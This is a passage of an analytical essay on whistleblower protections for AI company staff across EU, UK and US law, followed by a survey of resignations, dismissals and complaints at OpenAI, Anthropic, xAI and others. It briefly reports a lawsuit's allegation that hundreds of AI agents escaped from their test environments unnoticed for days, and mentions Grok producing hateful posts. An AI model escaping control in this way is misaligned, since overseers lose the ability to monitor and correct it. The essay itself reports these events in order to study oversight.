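It is less clear whether the office has enough people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission vice-president told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is far more expertise than the one AI specialist California's Attorney General set out to hire, but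 these officials must also supervise every other provider of general-purpose models in Europe.

The EU still depends on insiders for early warnings. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak security had worked in Europe and written to the AI Office instead, officials could have known about the problem before the attack, but they could not yet have forced OpenAI to fix it.

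### What the Code of Practice adds

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should promote a healthy "risk culture", and the Code lists signs of one. A company should tell its workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and make it easy to find, for instance on its website. It should not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks from its models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The Code's examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations.

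The Code is broader than the Directive in one respect, because it covers information about risks even when no one has broken a law. But it presents these points only as examples of good practice. An employee who lost her job could cite the Code as evidence of what her employer had promised, but she would need the Directive or another law to win her case.

These points are in the safety chapter, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed. Google and xAI may be following them even without publishing their full policies, since a company can make a policy available to its workers without making it public. Meta did not sign, but the Directive still applies to its European staff.

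### Reporting to Brussels from California

An employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool because the office supervises models on the European market wherever the developer is based. Although the AI Office pays no rewards, AIWI compares the arrangement to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which accepts tips from abroad and made about a fifth of its 2021 awards to people outside the United States.

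She would not normally get the Directive's protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch explain that it protects workers only if EU law governs their working relationship, whatever their citizenship. A Californian with an Irish employment contract could qualify, but a French citizen with an ordinary Californian contract could not. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* also warns that the office cannot protect American workers from retaliation.

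American law may not help her either. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to foreign regulators. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only disclosures to American officials and lawyers, so sending a company's test results to Brussels could expose her to a lawsuit. AIWI notes that she might have protection through the SEC if the company had misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure.

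Her main protection is therefore anonymity. If the company has broken SB 53, she would be safer reporting to California's Attorney General first. She would also be safer speaking to a lawyer before sending anything to Europe. Reporting to Europe makes more sense if she has found a breach of the AI Act that no American authority can act on.

### Britain

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and relies on its own Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. *Whistleblowing policy and procedure* (2025), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, cites the Act as the source of protection for the regulator's own staff. The Act covers workers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest when they report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal, so a tester at Google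 DeepMind in London could report a risk that the EU's AI Act does not address. The 1998 Act protects reports to an employer or to regulators on an official list more readily than reports to the press.

### The same report in four legal systems

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed tester finds that a large developer released a model without running a test it had promised in its safety framework. He reasonably believes that the missing test might have revealed a fault that could kill 20 people. A safety engineer on the developer's staff makes the same discovery. The model is on sale in the United States and Europe, and the company has not misled its investors.

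The table shows how the law stood in December 2026 for people working in each place. It also includes S. 1792, the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law | Is the contract tester protected? | Is the staff engineer protected? | For reporting what? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law today | No | No | Nothing in this case | Nobody in this case |
| S. 1792, if it became law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same condition | The danger, but not the breach of California law | A supervisor, regulator, law enforcement agency or member of Congress |
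| California | No, unless a court considers him an employee | Yes | The broken promise, but not the danger alone | The Attorney General, another government agency, or a manager or colleague who can investigate |
| New York | Probably | Yes | The danger, even if it is legal | A supervisor, or a public body, normally after trying to tell the employer |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | The skipped test, if it appears to breach the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the AI Office, and the public in some cases |

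In California, the engineer's protection depends on the promise in the framework. If the framework had never mentioned the test, SB 53 would protect her only for reporting a sufficiently large danger, and 20 deaths are too few to qualify. She would still be protected in New York.

The European result is less certain than it appears in the table. The whistleblower has to connect the missing test to the developer's duty under the AI Act to evaluate its model, because a safety framework is not a law in the EU. He needs only reasonable grounds for that connection, and the Directive sets no minimum number of deaths. But if the developer had replaced the promised test with an equally good one, it might have broken its framework without breaching the AI Act.

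Because of these differences, a whistleblower in San Francisco should quote the promise in the framework, one in Manhattan should explain the danger, and one in Dublin should describe what the developer failed to evaluate. A short report could do all three by naming the model, the promised test and the release date, and explaining how people might die.

Officials may also be unable to act on a report even when the law protects the person who made it. The tester in Manhattan may be safe from retaliation, but New York's frontier AI rules do not apply until January 2027, so state officials might have no rule to enforce against the developer. The AI Office could demand the test records and order the company to reduce the risk. California could seek a fine for the broken promise, but the contractor in San Francisco would risk losing his work if he reported it.

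## AI company staff who raised safety concerns

In law, a whistleblower is someone who reports a particular wrong or danger to a person who can act on it. Newspapers use the word more loosely, for almost anyone who leaves an AI company and criticises it. If an employee reports that managers released a certain model without a promised test, officials know which records to ask for, but a general claim that the industry is reckless gives them nothing to check, even if it is right.

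Since 2024, AI company staff have raised safety concerns both inside and outside their companies, and some have moved from one route to the other. Most of the evidence comes from the employees themselves, journalists' sources and court papers. Companies usually say little about individual staff, so the company's side of each case is shorter.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed why so few former OpenAI employees had criticised the company. When people left, OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company and from saying that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

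Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause that allowed this and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and his signature. The signature does not prove that he knew, since he may have signed without reading closely. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

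OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's shares, but the threat could still keep people quiet. The documents also let the company exclude former staff from the occasional events at which they could sell their shares. OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, so anyone excluded might have had no other buyer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, which put his vested shares at risk. He said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth, and The New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million. Those figures imply total wealth of about $2 million, of which about $300,000 would have remained if he had lost the shares. OpenAI removed that threat when it changed its policy in May.

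Kokotajlo told The New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to put more effort into safety, and that Altman agreed but changed little. Kokotajlo later resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work.

Kokotajlo also told the newspaper that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was supposed to approve new models before release. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The claim was among the easiest to check of those OpenAI's critics made publicly that year, because it concerned a specific model, country and missing approval.

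By August 2024, about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety were still at the company. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated protest. Some may have left for other reasons, such as a better job.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The Information reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team.

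In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said he shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning. He described the alleged leak as a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

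OpenAI said that it appreciated his concerns and that they did not lead to his dismissal. It also disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Both sides accept that he warned the company about security and that it later dismissed him, but they disagree about whether the warning was a reason.

Outsiders have never seen the document. The Decoder noted that nobody knew what the two men had allegedly leaked, but guessed that it concerned a secret reasoning project called Q*. No public evidence supports that guess. If the document was as harmless as Aschenbrenner says, an independent reader could have confirmed this quickly, but Aschenbrenner had no independent body to take it to.

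In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board. The appointment gave the board more security expertise, but no public evidence links it to the memo.

### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

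Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power, a claim people could compare with the 20 percent share that OpenAI had publicly promised. He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a law. A Lawfare commentary went further than the evidence in concluding that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. A company can give one research team too little computing power and still spend money on other safety work.

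Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied in a joint post that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI did not restore the team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so his career does not seem to have suffered, though a less famous researcher could not count on the same outcome.

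### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, did not give their names. The letter asked AI companies to do four things:

1. Stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics by taking away money they have earned.
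2. Create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns about risks with the public as well as these bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline. The hotline partly met the second request, but a hotline run for the company does not connect employees with a regulator or an independent organisation.

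Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general worries to what is happening inside the companies. The complaint is fair, because readers could not tell from the letter whether OpenAI had broken a safety rule, but the signatories were asking for permission to give that kind of detail. An employee who described a failed test could have broken a confidentiality agreement, and few laws would have protected her.

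OpenAI has since met the first request, at least for agreements that make shares conditional on silence. It still restricts the disclosure of trade secrets, so it has not accepted the fourth. That request is also the hardest for any company to grant, because an employee would decide for herself whether the other routes had failed.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's staff agreements, not about a dangerous model. They said the agreements required staff to waive their right to a whistleblower reward and to get the company's consent before telling federal officials about wrongdoing.

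The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements restricting what staff could say broke a rule the SEC already enforced. In 2023 the agency had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine the company for every improper agreement and to have it tell all current and former staff that they could report to the agency in confidence.

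OpenAI said that its policies safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers. The SEC investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it. The complainants stayed anonymous, so outsiders do not know whether they suffered for complaining. Their complaint reached an agency that could demand the agreements, which none of OpenAI's public critics had achieved by resigning.

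### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out his allegations. Kim joined in 2024 and soon became a senior leader. He says he repeatedly complained that xAI neglected the safety of its chatbot, Grok. He also alleges that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he wanted.

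According to the suit, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored Musk's instructions. If that is true, the disagreement was between two levels of management, and Kim needed a way to raise concerns without going through his own supervisor. He says he was about to do so in September 2025, in a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders, but Ba fired him just before it.

The timing supports Kim's case but does not prove it, since a manager may have already decided to dismiss him and done so before the presentation by coincidence. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. No ruling or settlement had been widely reported by early December 2026, so Kim's account of why he lost his job remains an allegation.

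Kim wants damages and, according to LeoDex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*, the return of shares he forfeited. He sued three days before SpaceX was due to list on the stock market. The timing gave his claim more publicity, and the listing probably made the shares easier to value. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had named him its president.

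Kim raised his concerns and was dismissed before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so he has to rely on the state's older laws on retaliation and wrongful dismissal. Those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, so his lawyers connect his warnings to lawbreaking. Their complaint says that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) lists the areas of law that Kim believes xAI risked violating, including consumer protection, unfair business practices, and rules on weapons and explosives.

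Kim was warning about breaches that might still happen, so xAI could argue that he reported a risk and not a violation. Kim could answer that Grok was already breaking the law in some respects, or that legal protection for whistleblowers would be useless if employees had to wait for the harm. His suit also points to Grok's later behaviour. The chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025, two months before Kim lost his job, and Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes the global anger after people used it to digitally undress others. These events show that his concerns were reasonable, but he must still link his complaints to his dismissal.

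SB 53 would have helped him with only some of his concerns. Grok giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction could qualify as a catastrophic risk, but hateful posts could not, no matter how many people read them.

### Robots, user data and drone footage

In November 2025, CNBC reported that Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, had sued the company. He says he warned executives that the robots could hit a person hard enough to fracture a skull, and that Figure dismissed him in September, days after his most detailed complaint. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false. A court could test part of his claim by measuring how hard the robots hit, which is much easier than judging whether a chatbot might one day help a terrorist.

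Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He says he told his managers that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. He also complained to the SEC and to OSHA, the workplace safety agency that handles retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Meta said that it dismissed him for poor performance and that OSHA had rejected his complaint. His case is about user data, not AI, but staff at any listed AI company can use the same legal channel.

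The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a former Google employee had complained to the SEC about the use of the company's AI. According to the complaint, Google helped an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage with its Gemini model in 2024. Google's published principles at the time ruled out using AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. The former employee argued that Google had misled investors by breaking a policy it had described to them. Google disputed this and said its support staff had answered an ordinary question from a customer who spent too little on AI to use it meaningfully.

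The complaint depended on the promise Google made in its published principles. Without that promise, Google's help to the contractor would have given the SEC little to investigate.

### The resignations of early 2026

Several people left AI companies within a few days of each other in February 2026. Their reasons had little in common, though reporters often treated the departures as one wave.

Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic, including defences against misuse of its models. In a resignation letter posted on 9 February, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls the letter cryptic and notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. An official could not have told from the letter whether Anthropic had broken any rule.

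Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she did not think advertising was wrong in itself, because the models are expensive to run. CNN (2026) reports her concern that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs without suspecting any ulterior motive. OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN. The advertisements were already public knowledge, so her criticism disclosed no secret.

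A third departure, made public that month, came closer to whistleblowing. According to Memorandum, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a vice-president of product policy after disagreements about a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) adds that she had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied, and said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. No public evidence settles whether her disagreements with the company led to her dismissal.

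In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. She said publicly that the company had announced the deal before properly defining limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She called this a process problem and said she respected Altman. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI may have set the right limits too hastily.

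### Jacob Coxon

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

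Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior staff were the most worried. Both had jobs to lose, though neither disclosed a breach of Anthropic's rules. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to requests for comment.

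Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because they would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later.

The press called Coxon a whistleblower, but it is hard to call him one in the legal sense. He warned that the whole industry was heading for disaster, rather than reporting that Anthropic had, for example, skipped a test, so even a regulator that fully agreed with him would have had no violation to investigate. Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reported that he repeated the warning to the New York City Council on 5 October.

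Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts the audience for Coxon's post at more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. Politicians from both main American parties responded within about two days. Lichtenberg suggests that the timing mattered most, because the public had already turned against AI companies over their data centres. He also warns that people tend to believe a claim more as they hear it repeated, whether or not it is true. The difference in views between Coxon's post and Sharma's does not reflect a similar difference in evidence.

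Staff can also speak publicly without resigning. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI research. A company cannot easily punish 1,300 people, but a letter that so many can sign is unlikely to mention a particular model or manager.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had often posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

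OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and damaged the trust its work depends on. They told NPR that this was a pretext.

Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought the company had said too little. In comments reported by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026), he accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret they like. But he argued that the public needed to know what kind of information was involved before it could judge such a drastic step. Details of how to build a new model would justify more secrecy than a description of how one had misbehaved.

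The law may offer the three researchers little protection even if the information revealed a serious danger, because SB 53 does not cover reports to a private evaluation organisation. If they had sent the same file to California's Attorney General, OpenAI would have taken a much greater legal risk by dismissing them. Two days before it confirmed the dismissals, OpenAI had signed the accord with President Trump that promised a larger role for external auditors.

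### David Robinson

David Robinson, who had led the safety team's work on transparency, left OpenAI days later, after three and a half years. According to ifanr, he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. These roles probably gave him unusually detailed knowledge of how OpenAI's practice compared with its published rules.

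Robinson explained his decision to resign in an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports Robinson's view that OpenAI had grown by trial and error and was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster.

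OpenAI responded that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It did not accuse Robinson of breaking any rule, and Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the three dismissals.

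ifanr quotes a less polite suggestion from online commenters, that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That would be useful to know, although wealth makes it easier for former employees to be honest and also means they risk little by leaving late.

Robinson described a culture and did not publicly accuse OpenAI of skipping a particular test. But he had supervised 12 safety reports, so an official could learn a lot by asking him which ones he would have delayed and whether anyone had overruled him.

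### What a compliance director would have had to report

Two of these episodes involve facts specific enough to compare with the duty to report in Braithwaite's scheme.

The first is the test in India. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article based on more than 90 interviews. The summary reports that OpenAI's directors learned of a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's procedures before they dismissed Altman in November 2023, and it lists the breach among the matters on which he had not been forthcoming with them. It does not name India, but Kokotajlo's allegation concerns the same board.

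A compliance director who discovered the test would have told management to stop it until the safety board approved it. If management had agreed, the director would not have told the regulator. If management had let the test continue, the director would have had to send the regulator a notice, which could have fitted on half a page, giving the model's name, the country, the missing approval and management's refusal to stop the test. Microsoft was running the test, so OpenAI's managers could not simply have ordered it to stop. They could have refused to supply the model, and the director could have reported whether they did.

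The duty would have existed only if a regulator had approved the rule. The Deployment Safety Board was a private arrangement between two companies, which they could have changed at any time.

In the second episode, two employees emailed OpenAI's executives to warn them about weak security, months before the attack on Hugging Face. A compliance director who received copies would have checked the warnings against the security rules in OpenAI's framework. If the test environments did not meet a rule and the executives refused to fix them, the director would have had to tell the regulator that spring or early summer. Officials could then have asked for an inspection before the attack.

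The director could not have reported the escape itself until someone noticed it. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a November 2026 lawsuit against five frontier developers, campaign groups allege that hundreds of agents escaped and that OpenAI took days to notice. A quarterly declaration signed during those days would have been made in good faith but inaccurate. The duty to report covers problems that management knows about and refuses to correct, so it would have been most useful at the time of the emails.

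### Which routes people used

The table lists the first route each person or group is known to have used, and how the matter later reached someone outside the company.

| Case | First known route | Route outside the company | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Chief executive | Press and open letter | Resigned; risked about $1.7 million in shares |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Colleagues and board members | Interviews | Dismissed; OpenAI denies a link |
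| Leike, OpenAI | Company leaders | Post on X | Resigned |
| Anonymous complainants, OpenAI | Not public | SEC | Not public |
| Kim, xAI | Supervisors | Court | Dismissed; no company comment |
| Gruendel, Figure AI | Executives | Court | Dismissed; company cites performance |
| Baig, Meta | Managers | SEC, OSHA and court | Dismissed; company cites performance |
| Former employee, Google | Not public | SEC | Not public |
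| Product policy vice-president, OpenAI | Inside the company | Press | Dismissed; OpenAI denies a link |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Not public | Post on X | Resigned |
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Not public | Newspaper essay | Resigned |
| Kalinowski, OpenAI | Not public | Public posts | Resigned |
| Two employees worried about security, OpenAI | Top executives | Press | Not public |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Not public | Post on X, then a city council | Resigned; lost unvested shares |
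| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI | Public posts and, allegedly, an outside organisation | Press | Dismissed; OpenAI cites mishandled information |
| Robinson, OpenAI | Not public | Magazine essay | Resigned |

In eight of the sixteen cases, the first known step was to tell someone inside the company, usually a manager or an executive. None of the eight is publicly known to have started with an anonymous hotline, though the table would miss anyone whose hotline report stayed anonymous. Only three cases reached a federal agency, and all three went to the SEC. People chose the SEC because it had a rule that fitted their complaint, even though its job is to protect investors.

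None of the sixteen is publicly known to have used the AI whistleblower channels that SB 53 or the EU's AI Office created. These channels are new and confidential, so staff may be using them without outsiders knowing.

In five of the six cases that ended in dismissal, the company gave a reason unrelated to safety. The companies cited poor performance in two cases, mishandled information in two and misconduct towards a colleague in one. In the sixth case, xAI gave no public reason. A company would give this kind of explanation whether it was punishing a critic or dismissing a poor employee. A regulator with access to personnel files could check whether managers had complained about the employee's work before the employee first reported a safety concern or only afterwards.

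The sixteen cases are not a fair sample of what happens when AI staff raise concerns. OpenAI accounts for ten of them, perhaps because it treats its critics worse, but perhaps also because more of its critics know journalists. Senior and well-known people are easier to quote. Above all, the public hardly ever hears about concerns that managers resolved quickly, because a tester who reports an unfinished test and sees her manager delay the release has no reason to go public.

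Judging AI companies by the concerns that reach the press can make a good company look worse than a bad one. For example, staff at one developer might raise 100 concerns in a year. Managers fix 80, and four of the 20 people they ignore go to the press. At a second developer, staff also raise 100 concerns, but managers fix only 20 and have frightened staff so badly that just one of the 80 people they ignore goes to the press. Newspaper readers would see four scandals at the first company and one at the second, although the second ignored four times as many warnings.
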